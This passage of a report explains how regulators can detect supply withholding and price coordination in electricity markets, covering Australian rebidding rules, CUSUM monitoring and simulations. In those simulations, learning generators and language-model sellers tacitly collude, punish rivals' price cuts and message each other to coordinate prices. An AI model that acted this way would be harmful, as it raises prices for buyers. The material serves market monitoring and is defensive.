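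| 12:10 the day before | 60 | 60 | 60 | First offer | Desk 1, version 4.1 |
| 17:20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | New fuel price | Desk 1, version 4.1 |
| 17:58 | 45 | 45 | 60 | Technical limit | Desk 1, version 4.2 |
| 18:01, for the next interval | 60 | 60 | 60 | Limit removed | Desk 1, version 4.2 |

If the market operator keeps only final offers, its archive shows that A offered all 45 units it had declared available, so A appears to have withheld nothing. Because A offered 60 units before and after, the drop looks like a brief fault at worst. The full log shows that A was offering all 60 units until two minutes before the deadline. Until then, anyone forecasting the price from the submitted offers would have expected 40. The actual price was 70, and a rival whose plant takes ten minutes to start had no time to react.

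An investigator can use the other columns to decide what to check. A's declared capacity fell by 15 units although its last test showed 60, so if the drop was real, the plant's sensor data for 17:58 should show a fault. A switched to version 4.2 of its program some time after 17:20, so the investigator should also check every other plant that runs that version. None of this proves that A withheld the units, since a plant can break down two minutes before a deadline.

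The stated reason for an automated offer is only a label that a program attached, so an investigator needs the data behind it. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) suggests that sellers record what triggered a revision, the thresholds the program applied and any standing instructions to an outside provider. Logs that capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each decision would be enough. These suggestions are not yet binding, and they do not include recording the program's version. Sellers should record that too, because an investigator who has the version and the inputs can rerun the program and see what it would have offered with, say, a different forward position. A language model can give a different answer each time, so the log must also include the answer it gave.

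### How rebidding works in Australia

In Australia's national electricity market, which clears every five minutes, a revised offer is called a rebid. Each generator divides its capacity among ten price bands by 12:30 pm on the day before. It can then move quantities between bands until the market clears, but it cannot change the bands' prices. A generator can therefore withhold economically by moving some megawatts from a low-priced band to one near the price cap, without changing its declared capacity.

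Until October 2021, sellers received the average of the six five-minute prices in each half-hour. If the price was 50 dollars for 25 minutes and 9,500 for the last five, every seller received 1,625 dollars per megawatt-hour for everything it sold in that half-hour. A seller that withdrew capacity just before the last five minutes raised the price of what it had already produced, and its rivals had almost no time to respond. After an early spike, generators instead moved capacity to the price floor of −1,000 dollars, to sell as much as possible at an average that was already high. According to RenewEconomy, the market operator, AEMO, found that prices effectively stopped falling to the floor after spikes once sellers were paid each five-minute price separately. Fuel costs had not changed overnight, so this is good evidence that the payment formula caused the pattern.

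RenewEconomy's *Coal plant outages and rebidding* quotes the AER's description of one late rebid. At 6:04 pm, the generating company InterGen moved 70 megawatts from the price floor to the cap for the interval ending at 6:10, about a minute before that interval began. The market needed only 22 megawatts of high-priced capacity, offered at $13,200. InterGen cited a change in the Queensland price, as it did for a similar rebid eight days later.

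The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) studied such rebids for its final determination on the *National Electricity Amendment (Bidding in Good Faith) Rule 2015* (2015). It found that recent late rebidding in Queensland had caused price spikes, especially towards the end of half-hours. The spikes also raised the price of cap contracts, which insure buyers against prices above a set level. Consultants for the AEMC estimated that deliberately late rebidding had added about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour to the price of Queensland caps in late 2014 and 7 dollars in early 2015, or about 170 million dollars across the market. The AEMC acknowledged that it is hard to establish causes with a statistical model and treated the figure as an order-of-magnitude guide.

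### The Stanwell case

In February 2008, Stanwell Corporation was the largest electricity supplier in Queensland. The Australian Energy Regulator took it to court over eight rebids, or revised offers, its traders made on two days that month. The rules then required sellers to make offers in good faith, which meant genuinely intending to honour them unless the conditions behind them changed. *Australian Energy Regulator v Stanwell Corporation Limited* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia's judgment, reconstructs the trading almost minute by minute.

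On the afternoon of 22 February, the price fell from a very high level to 54.86 dollars. A Stanwell trader moved 50 megawatts from a low price band to the highest one, and the next price was 94.95 dollars. He then moved another 50 megawatts, and the price jumped to 9,899.95 dollars. Together, the two moves involved about 3% of the almost 3,000 megawatts Stanwell was offering that day.

The AER argued that no material conditions had changed between the two rebids, so the trader could not have genuinely intended to honour the first. Justice Dowsett disagreed, reasoning that a trader can intend to honour an offer when he makes it, even if he knows he is free to revise it again if the price doesn't rise. He also held that each new five-minute price was a change in conditions, or evidence of one, even if the price stayed the same, because the trader could see from it how the market had responded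 to his last rebid. On this reading, a seller has a new justification every five minutes for revising an offer.

Stanwell won the case, but it may still have withheld capacity. The judge accepted that the trader wanted to push the price up, and the AER conceded that traders could rebid for that purpose. The dispute was about whether the traders meant what they offered. According to expert evidence in the case, a typical coal plant cost an average of 40 dollars per megawatt-hour, including 25 to 35 dollars for building it. That leaves 5 to 15 dollars for running it, so the capacity the trader moved would probably have been profitable to sell at 54.86 dollars. Moving it looks like withholding by the definition used here, but the good-faith rule did not prohibit it.

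The case also shows the value of records made at the time. The judge found the traders' testimony and log entries more useful than the company's later written answers, which lawyers and managers had helped edit. One trader said that references to "upward pressure on prices" had been deleted on legal advice. The traders had not kept the notes they made during the day. Investigators cannot cross-examine a bidding program about what it intended three years earlier, so they depend much more on the log when the seller is an AI.

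### The rule against false or misleading offers

After the AER's defeat, South Australia's energy minister asked for a stricter rule. The AEMC responded with the *National Electricity Amendment (Bidding in Good Faith) Rule 2015 No. 13* (2015), which took effect on 1 July 2016 and replaced the good-faith requirement with a ban on false or misleading offers. Each offer now counts as a statement to the market that the seller will not change it unless it learns of a change in the conditions behind it. The statement is false or misleading if the seller did not intend to honour it or had no reasonable basis for making it. A court may infer either from the seller's other rebids and patterns in its conduct.

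A seller must also rebid as soon as practicable after learning of the change that prompts the rebid. For rebids submitted from 15 minutes before the trading interval onwards, the seller must record its reasons, when the event happened and when it became aware of the event. A monitor can use these records to measure how long the seller took to respond. A human trader may have been busy for 20 minutes, but a seller whose program reads new data every five minutes needs a better explanation for waiting until the deadline.

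The minister had proposed a broader rule that would also have barred sellers from citing unmet expectations as a reason to revise an offer again. The AEMC rejected this because it thought markets find efficient prices through such adjustments. A seller whose first withdrawal fails to raise the price may therefore still be able to cite that failure to justify a second. The Australian Energy Council (2018), an industry body, reported that the AEMC had found no rise in late rebidding two years after the rule took effect, although total rebidding had grown.

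Private claimants have tried competition law instead. Stillwater Pastoral, a farming business, accused the generators Stanwell and CS Energy of using late rebids to create price spikes that rivals could not answer in time. In *Stillwater Pastoral Company Pty Ltd v Stanwell Corporation Ltd* (2024), a Federal Court of Australia judge dismissed the claim and found that neither company had a substantial degree of market power, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in *Large, but not in charge*. Stillwater appealed. At the hearing, Stanwell told the court that its rebids were rational responses to changing price forecasts (Sinha, 2026, *Stanwell rejects Stillwater's 'deliberate late rebidding' claim in Australian appeal*).

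### Seventy-three million rebids

Rebids rose from 5.4 million in 2020 to 73 million in 2025, according to the AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026). Registered units rose only from 295 to 420, so most of the increase comes from more frequent revisions per unit. The average unit submitted about 189,000 offers in 2025, or more than 500 a day. Batteries account for most of the growth, with 49 million rebids in 2025, up from 2.6 million in 2020. Their charge changes quickly, and so does the value of saving it. Many also sell several services at once and use software to move capacity between those services.

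Most of these offers have little to do with withheld energy, because about 68 million were for frequency services, the rapid adjustments that keep the grid stable, and 12 million were for energy. There were still about 33,000 energy offers a day, and 73% of them came from batteries.

Reading the stated reasons would not help much even if someone had the time. RenewEconomy describes a late rebid in which Neoen, the owner of the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, moved 80 megawatts from low to high prices, which set the price for the next interval. Neoen's stated reason was "updated state of charge". A battery's charge changes whenever it is used, so the same reason would be true of almost any revision. The Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer group, argues in its *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026) that there is currently no way to tell whether a generator has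 a legitimate reason for a rebid or simply wants more profit. Part of the difficulty is that a price-taker also revises its offers to make more profit, so a profit motive does not show that a generator is under-supplying strategically.

The AER found no sign of sustained market power across the market. It thinks automated bidding may make prices more efficient, but sees risks of manipulation and collusion. It calls the volume of data a significant challenge for monitoring. It has put off revising its formal guideline on rebidding.

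In one case study, the AER compared seven large batteries in New South Wales in 2025. Two belonged to owners with no other generation, and five to companies for which batteries made up less than a quarter of the portfolio. In the tightest market conditions, the two standalone batteries offered an average of 60% of their capacity below the market price, while the other five offered 35%. The profit condition predicts this difference, because a company with other plants gains more from a high price. But such a company may also keep a battery in reserve in case one of its generators fails while it has customers to supply. And because only two batteries were standalone, differences in how their owners operate could explain much of the gap. The AER found a similar difference in Victoria, and a less clear one in Queensland and South Australia. It says the behaviour may be economic withholding if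 costs and operating needs cannot explain it, but that such withholding is not necessarily unlawful.

### Reading the timing

The timing of revisions can be informative even when the reasons are not. Ride-hailing platforms, for example, raise fares when few drivers are available for the number of passengers. In 2019, many drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington took advantage of this by switching off their apps together shortly before several flights landed, waiting for the fare to rise and then switching them on again.

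*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) uses a game-theoretic model to work out when drivers profit from going offline to raise fares. A driver who goes offline risks missing a passenger, and gains only if enough others do the same and passengers still accept the higher fare. Airports suit the scheme because drivers wait together and many arriving passengers need a ride soon.

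Schröder and colleagues then looked for signs of artificial shortages in fares from 137 locations around the world. They separated slow changes in the fare, which mostly follow demand over the day, from fast ones. An artificial shortage ends when the drivers return, so it shows up as repeated short spikes on top of the slow pattern. Fares in Washington and some other places had this shape. The spikes can flag possible artificial shortages but can't prove them, because several planes landing at once can also cause a short spike. A platform could check far more directly with its own log-in records. The drivers had to agree on when to log off, but a program that schedules a whole fleet would not need anyone's agreement.

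In a log of offers, strategic under-supply appears as capacity that disappears shortly before the deadline and returns once the high price is set, like A's 15 units. Late revisions alone are weak evidence, because honest sellers also revise late as their forecasts improve. Comparing a seller's withdrawals with its additions is more useful. Good and bad news about capacity should arrive at similar times, so if a seller adds capacity throughout the hour but withdraws it mostly in the last two minutes, the difference needs an explanation. Monitors can also compare the seller's revisions with those for similar units that have other owners.

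### Adding up small gaps with CUSUM

Some sellers withhold a little supply for hours, with no suspicious timing. Each gap between the benchmark and the offer is then small enough to be an ordinary error in the benchmark, and only the run of gaps is unusual. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output, is a standard way to detect such runs.

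For each interval, the monitor calculates the standardised gap

$$z_t = \frac{\text{benchmark quantity} - \text{offered quantity}}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of this gap in honest periods. A positive $z_t$ means that the seller offered less than expected. The monitor then updates a running score,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

and raises an alarm when the score passes 5. An honest seller's gaps average zero, so subtracting 0.5 each time keeps pulling its score back down. The score cannot go below zero, so a seller cannot build up credit by offering generously in the morning and use it to withhold in the evening.

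In the following example, the benchmark is 100 units and $\sigma$ is 10. The seller withholds about ten units starting in the fourth interval.

| Interval | Units offered | $z$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 94 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 101 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 88 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 82 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 93 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 87 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 98 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
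| 10 | 84 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 90 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 86 | 1.4 | 5.2 |

The alarm comes in the ninth interval of withholding, although no offer is as much as two standard deviations below the benchmark. A monitor that flagged only individual offers at least three standard deviations below the benchmark would take 44 intervals on average to detect the same behaviour, and would raise slightly more false alarms.

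The detection delay, the time between the start of the behaviour and the alarm, depends on how much the seller withholds. These averages assume that the gaps are independent and normally distributed.

| Lasting gap, in standard deviations | Average number of intervals until an alarm | Time with five-minute intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest seller) | 938 | 3.3 days |
| 0.25 | about 140 | 12 hours |
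| 0.5 | 38 | 3.2 hours |
| 1 | about 10 | 52 minutes |
| 2 | 4 | 20 minutes |

At one false alarm per seller every 3.3 days, a monitor that watches 100 sellers checks 28,800 offers a day and raises about 31 false alarms. If two sellers withhold that day and the monitor catches both, only about one alarm in 16 is correct. Raising the threshold from 5 to about 8.4 would cut the false alarms to one a day, but would increase the average delay in detecting a gap of one standard deviation from 52 to 86 minutes. The higher threshold is worth the delay if the behaviour lasts all evening, but not for short withdrawals, which CUSUM tends to miss even at the lower threshold.

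The row for 0.25 also applies to an honest seller whose benchmark is too high by a quarter of a standard deviation. Such a seller sets off a false alarm about every 12 hours, so 100 of them would set off about 200 a day.

### Errors that last

The independence assumption fails in most real markets. A benchmark that relies on a bad price forecast at 18:00 will probably still be wrong at 18:05, so CUSUM adds up the same error repeatedly.

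Take an extreme case in which the monitor updates its benchmark once an hour and the error stays the same for all 12 intervals. Starting from zero, the score passes 5 within the hour whenever

$$12\,(z - 0.5) > 5, \quad \text{or} \quad z > 0.92 .$$

An honest seller has such an error in 18% of hours, so the monitor would get more than 430 false alarms a day for 100 sellers. If the errors were independent and of the same size, it would get 31.

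Statisticians often deal with this by predicting each gap from the previous one and running CUSUM on the unexplained part. This restores the false-alarm rate if the prediction model is right, but it makes withholding harder to detect. Suppose the correlation between one gap and the next is 0.9, and a seller starts to withhold one standard deviation. The model doesn't predict the first gap, but it predicts most of each later one, leaving only about 0.23 standard deviations unexplained. The average detection delay grows from 52 minutes to more than 12 hours. Whatever statistical method is used, twelve gaps that share one error contain little more information than a single gap.

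A monitor can also set the threshold by replaying past data and choosing the level that would have produced an acceptable number of alarms. This is safer than relying on the figure of 938 because the replay keeps the real correlations. But like Mansur's second benchmark, it needs a period in which the seller did not withhold.

Errors can also be correlated between sellers. If the benchmarks for all 100 sellers use the same forecast, a bad forecast can set off dozens of alarms at once. The average is still 31 alarms a day if each seller's gaps are independent over time, but the alarms come in clusters with quiet days between them. If 30 batteries trigger alarms at 18:20, an error in the monitor's forecast may explain all of them.

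### Ranking alarms by price effect

Nobody can properly investigate 31 alarms a day, so it is sensible for the monitor to rank them by what the missing capacity cost buyers. The monitor clears the market again with the missing units offered at their benchmark price, as US operators do in their impact tests. It then multiplies the price difference by the quantity buyers took. In the four-seller example, A's 15 missing units cost buyers 3,000. If D withheld all 20 of its units while the others made honest offers, its gap would be larger than A's but would cost buyers nothing.

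The Stanwell case shows how much this can change the order. Moving 100 megawatts out of almost 3,000 would be a barely noticeable gap in quantity, but the move came with a price of nearly $9,900, which would put it at the top of the list.

The AER instead starts with extreme prices and then lists the rebids that contributed to them. Its *Significant Electricity Prices April to June 2026* (2026) does this for events such as those in Queensland on 20 April and South Australia on 21 and 22 June. The title of the report for the same quarter a year earlier, *Electricity prices above $5,000 MWh* (2025), indicates how extreme a price had to be. This method uses staff efficiently, but it misses a seller that adds a dollar or two to the price every evening, as the typical Australian battery in Eschenbaum's study may have done. To find that seller, the monitor should also add up each seller's price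 effects over weeks.

A high rank does not make an alarm more likely to be correct. The second clearing uses the same benchmark as the alarm, so if a wrong benchmark causes a false alarm in a tight hour, the calculated price effect will also be large and incorrect.

Testing sellers one at a time can also exonerate all of them. Suppose A and B each keep back 11 units in the same interval. C sells its ten spare units, D supplies the other 12 and the price is 70. If the monitor restores only A's units, D still has to supply one unit and the price stays at 70. The same happens if it restores only B's. Each seller's measured effect on the price is zero, although together they cost buyers 3,000. The monitor therefore has to clear the market again with all of that interval's missing units restored, and then with the units of different combinations of sellers restored.

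## Telling coordination from market power and from error

When A and B each withhold 11 units, neither affects the price on its own, so each would earn more by selling them. The table compares this with A alone withholding 11 units.

| | Only A keeps back 11 | A and B each keep back 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 70 | 70 |
| Buyers pay | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| A's profit | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| A's profit if it offered everything and B changed nothing | 1,200 | 3,000 |

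When only A withholds, its own market power explains why. When both do, A gives up 440 and B gives up 550, which could be due to coordination or error. If the sellers are coordinating, A may withhold because it expects that selling its 11 withheld units would lead B to sell everything too, lowering the price to 40 and A's profit to 1,200. That response would also cut B's profit from 950 to 600, so B would do it only to make A withhold again. If the cause is error, A's program may have learned that withholding the 11 units keeps the price at 70, which was true while B offered everything, and may not have adjusted since B began to withhold.

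Price and profit cannot distinguish coordination from error here, because both explanations fit the right-hand column equally well. The explanations differ only in what B would do if A sold its units, and the records don't show that as long as A keeps withholding.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If A is using its own market power, the operator can replace A's offers with cost-based ones, or a regulator can make A sell more of its output forward or give other companies control of some of A's capacity. Alberta gave other companies control through arrangements that "virtually divested" plants from its large incumbents. *Evaluating the Impact of Divestitures on Competition* (Brown, Eckert and Shaffer, 2023) analyses these arrangements. Some regulators accept this use of market power. Alberta's rules explicitly allowed companies to use market power on their own, so that high prices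 could pay for building plants.

If A and B are coordinating, restoring only A's offer leaves the price at 70, so the regulator has to weaken the sellers' ability to react to each other, for example by publishing less about their offers, or use competition law if there is an agreement. If the programs have misread the market, their owners are losing money and have good reason to fix them once they learn of the error. Splitting up one of these companies may just produce two companies with the same faulty program.

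### Four generators on a seven-node grid

In a simulation, researchers can make A sell its units and watch what B does. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did this with their four generators, which learn how steeply to raise their asking prices above cost. For example, with a cost of 20 euros and a slope of 60, a generator offers the first twelfth of its capacity at 22.5 euros and the last at 77.5. The generator engages in economic withholding if the expensive part goes unsold.

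The four generators supply a seven-node grid adapted from an earlier study, where it was designed as a small market in which strong collusion could arise. Their combined capacity is 157 megawatts, and total demand is 66, 85 or 96 megawatts. Without the largest generator, the other three could still supply 115 megawatts, so no generator is pivotal in the market as a whole. However, transmission line limits can still make a generator indispensable to a particular location.

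Seredyński and Tsaousoglou combined the three demand levels with three sets of costs: 20 euros for every generator, a range from 10 to 30, and a range from 1 to 40. They ran each combination with and without line limits, for 18 settings in total. Demand and costs stayed constant within a setting, so once the random experimentation in training had ended, any change in the offers came from the generators reacting to the market and to each other. After each clearing, a generator saw its own output, its own profit and the price at every node, but not its rivals' offers. Training lasted 100,000 clearings per setting.

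Without line limits, prices were only modestly above the level that honest offers would produce, but with them prices were much higher, especially when demand was high and costs were similar. Market power alone could explain this, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three settings for closer tests, all with line limits. They looked for settings where offers were fairly stable and not simply at the highest permitted slope, and where at least one generator could gain by changing its offer alone. Because they chose the most suspicious cases, the results do not show how often learning generators coordinate.

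#### Forcing one generator to compete

The punishment test replaced one trained generator's strategy with a calculation. At each clearing, this generator made the offer that maximised its immediate profit, assuming that its rivals would repeat their latest offers. The other three kept their learned strategies. If these three were sustaining high prices through threats, they should lower their asking prices for a while, which would reduce the deviating generator's profit, and then gradually return to their old offers.

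This happened in both settings with low demand. When costs ranged from 1 to 40, all three rivals cut their asking prices. When costs ranged from 10 to 30, only two did, but that was enough to make the deviation unprofitable. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that the third left the others to bear the cost of punishing. In the setting with medium demand, the rivals barely responded and the deviating generator kept its gain.

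#### Removing memory and foresight

Coordination requires sellers to remember what their rivals did and to care about future profits. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore retrained the generators with almost no memory and almost no weight on the future. Asking prices did not systematically fall. But when they again forced one generator to compete, the punishment in the low-demand settings disappeared and the rivals' offers hardly moved.

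High offers therefore didn't depend on the threat of punishment, probably because of the line limits. Ending the coordination in these settings might leave much of the high price in place, though the study doesn't measure how much.

#### Letting the generators respond in turn

In the last test, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou started from the learned offers and repeatedly let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable immediate response. If the generators had been holding back to avoid competition, the first to switch should gain, and profits should later fall below their original level as the others adjust. Both low-demand settings broadly followed this pattern, but the medium-demand setting did not.

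| Setting | Rivals punish | Punishment disappears without memory and foresight | Switching pays at first, then profits fall | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, costs 1 to 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tacit collusion plus grid limits |
| Low demand, costs 10 to 30 | Yes, two of three rivals | Yes | Yes | Tacit collusion plus grid limits |
| Medium demand, costs 1 to 40 | No | No punishment to remove | No | Grid limits |

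#### How strong the evidence is

The punishment test is the most informative of the three, but it lacks a suitable comparison. When one seller lowers its price, a rival that maximizes only its immediate profit will often do the same, because its most profitable offer has changed. The second round of training doesn't rule this out, since generators with almost no memory can hardly react to a price cut, whether to punish it or to protect their profit. Generators with full memory that maximize only immediate profit would have been a better comparison.

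The turn-taking test has trouble distinguishing coordination from error. If all four generators had mistakenly learned to ask too much, the first to correct its offer could gain and profits could fall as the others followed, just as they could under coordination.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou judged the patterns by their shape and report no repeated training runs, so another run of the same setting might have turned out differently. During training, the part of the program that scores each generator's decisions could use information about the whole market, which competing companies would not normally share. The two positive results are still reasonable evidence that learning generators can coordinate without being instructed to. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their findings an "alarm bell" and not conclusive.

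### Testing for enforcement

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) test how a seller responds to a rival's price cut in a simpler market where two sellers set prices. They copy a running simulation, including each agent's history, notes and future random numbers. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price by 10% for a single period. They then let both versions run and compare the other agent's prices between them.

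Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and the copy forces one of them down to 1.63. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the whole cut, a response of 1 per unit. A rival that only maximised its current profit would also follow part of the cut, roughly 0.3 to 0.4 per unit. Tran and Yu therefore count high prices as enforced only if the rival follows the cut by more than this and the agent that made the cut loses money.

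They applied this test to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, after training it by reinforcement learning against different partners. Each row of the table shows one training run, tested with two copies of the trained model as the sellers. The price index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Training partner | Price index | Profit relative to Nash | Response per unit of a 10% cut | Gain from the cut, as a share of Nash profit per period |
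|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A rival that repeats the model's last price | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that often undercuts | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The last two rows have almost the same prices and profits, with each model charging twice its cost nearly all the time. But the models trained against the imitating rival would let a competitor undercut them and keep the gain, while those trained against the undercutting rival would match the cut and make it unprofitable.

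Tran and Yu attribute the models' behavior to what was profitable against their training partners. The imitating rival never cut its price first, so the model trained against it learned to keep its price high but not how to respond to a cut. The undercutting rival soon returned to a high price whether or not the model responded, so matching its cuts was immediately profitable. Matching happens to enforce high prices when two such models face each other, which could occur if competing companies deploy the same one.

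The enforcement is fragile. Seven of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced models that kept prices well above the Nash level when paired with their own copies, but only four of those pairs enforced the high prices, two of them narrowly. With so few runs, the true share of runs that produce enforced high prices could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. In re-runs, price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them.

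Without help, none of the language models learned to start the costly price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival. A war would have been profitable over a whole training session, but the models tried only 5 to 23 in each of the nine runs, out of about 40,000 responses to a price cut. When Tran and Yu forced a war in one response out of ten, the model learned to use it in all four runs, though in three of them mostly in situations like those where they had forced it.

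#### What error looks like

Before training, Qwen3-0.6B set prices far above the monopoly level, with an index of 13.1, and earned 13% of the Nash profit because it was pricing itself out of the market. Anyone looking only at prices would mistake this for extreme collusion.

Tran and Yu check for this kind of error by changing the units, multiplying all costs and values by ten. A seller that understands the market should then multiply its price by ten as well. The model trained against itself had learned to add 0.50 to its cost, close to the Nash markup of 0.47. After the change the Nash markup was about 4.73, but the model still added 0.50, so it had learned a number that happened to suit the original market.

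They also tested agents that choose quantities, which is closer to under-supply. Two traders know what an asset is worth, and the more they order, the more the price moves against them. At the Nash equilibrium each orders 0.71 units for every unit of value, while in a cartel each would order 0.53 and earn an eighth more. Simple learning programs called Q-learners covered 86% of the distance from the Nash level to the cartel level. But when one ordered more, the other never reacted, and the first gained 23% of a period's Nash profit.

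The Q-learners placed small orders because of a flaw in how they learned. Random orders from other traders sometimes made a large order lose money, and the Q-learner then stopped trying large orders. Q-learners that gave no weight to future profits, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, ordered even less. The Q-learners stopped holding back when Tran and Yu used a learning rule that also updates the estimated value of orders the program did not place. An investigator who inferred collusion from the low quantities would have been wrong, and the right remedy was a better learning rule.

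#### What this means for studies of outcomes

Many studies of AI collusion use an outcome index, which places prices, quantities or profits between a competitive level and a collusive one. Tran and Yu's results are a strong reason not to treat a high index as proof of coordination. They are also a reason for caution about the Cournot studies, where language models produced less than the Nash quantity but nobody tested whether the models would punish a firm for producing more.

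Correlations between prices are not reliable evidence of punishment. An earlier study had treated GPT-4's tendency to follow its rival's previous price as such evidence. Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b to care only about the current period, which gave it no reason to punish its rival, and found that its tendency to follow the rival's previous price was twice as strong as GPT-4's.

An outcome index can also miss an agent that punishes. GPT-5.2, which Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, matched 10% price cuts almost exactly. It was the only one of nine prompted language models in the pricing game that punished, but only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices. When Tran and Yu restarted one of these two sessions with an instruction to maximise only current profit, the model lowered its price by 0.40 for each unit of a rival's cut, about what self-interest predicts. Changing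 one sentence of its instructions could therefore be enough to stop this model from punishing, although the test used a single session.

The study is limited because its pricing market has only two sellers, most of the trained models are very small, and a seller that punishes only repeated cuts could pass the test. A result also applies only to the version of the agent tested, and the owner can change the agent afterwards. But one example is enough to establish Tran and Yu's main conclusion, and they have several examples of two markets with the same prices and profits where only one has enforcement.

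### Tests that do not need a copy of the agent

A regulator that investigates a live market often has only the offers. It can still use some of these tests.

| Test | Needs a copy of the agent? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to compete and watch the others | Yes, of every seller that might react | A simulated market |
| Remove memory and foresight | Yes, and the means to retrain it | A simulated market |
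| Change the units or the objective | Yes | A simulated market |
| Calculate what a seller would gain by changing its offer | No | All sellers' offers, costs and contracts |
| Watch reactions to a rival's outage or unexpected output | No | Dates and causes of the events |

If the agent can't be copied, Tran and Yu suggest testing it in a replica of its market, or arranging price cuts in some markets and comparing those markets with similar ones. They expect the second method to be less precise.

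#### Recorded offers in Alberta

Brown and Eckert (2019), in *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, used recorded offers to test for coordination among electricity companies in Alberta. Alberta's grid operator published every offer, without the companies' names, about ten minutes after each hour. TransCanada's asking prices ended in amounts that differed by multiples of nine cents and shifted in a seven-day cycle. On certain days, Capital Power made high-priced offers exactly one dollar apart. Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018) showed in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets* that companies could often recognise particular rivals from such patterns.

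In 2013, Alberta's market monitor alleged that large companies were using the patterns to signal that they would keep some capacity at high prices for the rest of the day. Rivals could then raise their own offers without fear of being undercut. There are innocent explanations too. People in the industry told Brown and Eckert that a company might mark its offers to find them quickly in public data. An employee might also use a pattern for personal reasons, such as boredom.

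Brown and Eckert compared each company's expected profit from its actual offers with what it could have earned from other offers, given what its rivals did. They allowed for uncertain demand and wind, and for the costs of starting plants and changing their output. TransCanada and Capital Power could each have earned more by changing only its own offers. Capital Power could have done so just by lowering its asking prices. Its potential gain, up to 18.5% of its average hourly profit, was larger on days when it used its pattern. A third company, ATCO, also changed its offers on those days, but in a way that maximised its own profit. It could benefit from its rivals' high prices without coordinating with them.

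Like A and B in the example, TransCanada and Capital Power gave up immediate profit, which is hard to explain by market power alone. Their offers could still have been an error. Brown and Eckert cite research on Texas that attributed small companies' unprofitable offers to a lack of sophistication. Forward contracts are another possible explanation. In England and Wales, the two largest generators could have earned more by asking lower prices, but they may have wanted a high market price to get better prices for later contracts.

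The connection with the pattern days makes a constant error less likely, though Capital Power may have used its pattern when the market was tight and the same error would have cost more. Alberta's utilities commission ended the publication of offers in 2017 because publishing them could lead to coordination, but it did not rule on whether any coordination had occurred. The offers came from human-run companies, so the case tests the method but is not evidence about AI sellers.

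The calculation can also fail by giving a "best" offer whose price falls as the quantity rises, as Brown and Eckert (2019) found in *Analyzing Firm Behaviour in Restructured Electricity Markets*. A market that accepts the cheapest units first cannot use such an offer.

#### Outages and other natural events

A rival's outage can help separate market power from the other explanations. Suppose A alone is withholding 11 units, and then B loses 11 units to a genuine fault. The price will stay at 70 even if A offers everything, so a seller maximizing its own profit will offer all its units and earn 3,000 instead of 2,560. If A keeps withholding, it may be following a fixed rule that no longer suits the market, or avoiding a move that B might treat as cheating.

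To separate coordination from error, an investigator needs an event that looks like cheating. Suppose A and B are each withholding 11 units, and B then has to run at full power for a technical test. A can now keep the price at 70 by itself, so it maximizes its immediate profit by continuing to withhold. A program with a fixed rule would also continue. But if A punishes B by offering everything, the price falls to 40 and A loses 1,360. A seller that repeatedly accepts a loss this large after unexpected increases in a rival's output is probably trying to influence the rival.

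Such events are harder to interpret than a controlled test. A heatwave can break one plant and raise demand for all the others, and if B announces its test in advance, A has no reason to punish B. An investigator therefore needs to study many events and compare each reaction with what a seller pursuing its own profit would have done.

Unexpected wind is a more common source of such events, because it lowers the price just as secret selling by a rival would. When sellers can see only the price, they may punish each other by mistake. Tran and Yu saw this with traders they had told to punish whenever total orders were too large. Random orders triggered so many punishments that the two traders' combined orders averaged 0.97 per unit of value instead of the agreed 0.70. Short bouts of unprofitably low asking prices after unexpected wind are therefore worth checking.

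### Messages between sellers

When sellers can send messages, those messages are one place to look for proof of coordination. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much messages matter in a simulated metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. Each seller could sell one lot per round for 30 rounds. A lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and the paper took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. In some sessions, each seller could send a message to all the others once per round.

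| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 451 (381 to 521) |
| Without messages | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | 613 (385 to 919) |
| With messages and pressure from a chief executive | 96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | 378 (200 to 593) |

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher and more similar prices, and their written plans showed more attempts to coordinate. But their average trade price was barely above 90, and its interval overlaps the one for sessions without messages. With only ten sessions per condition, the effect on trade prices is uncertain.

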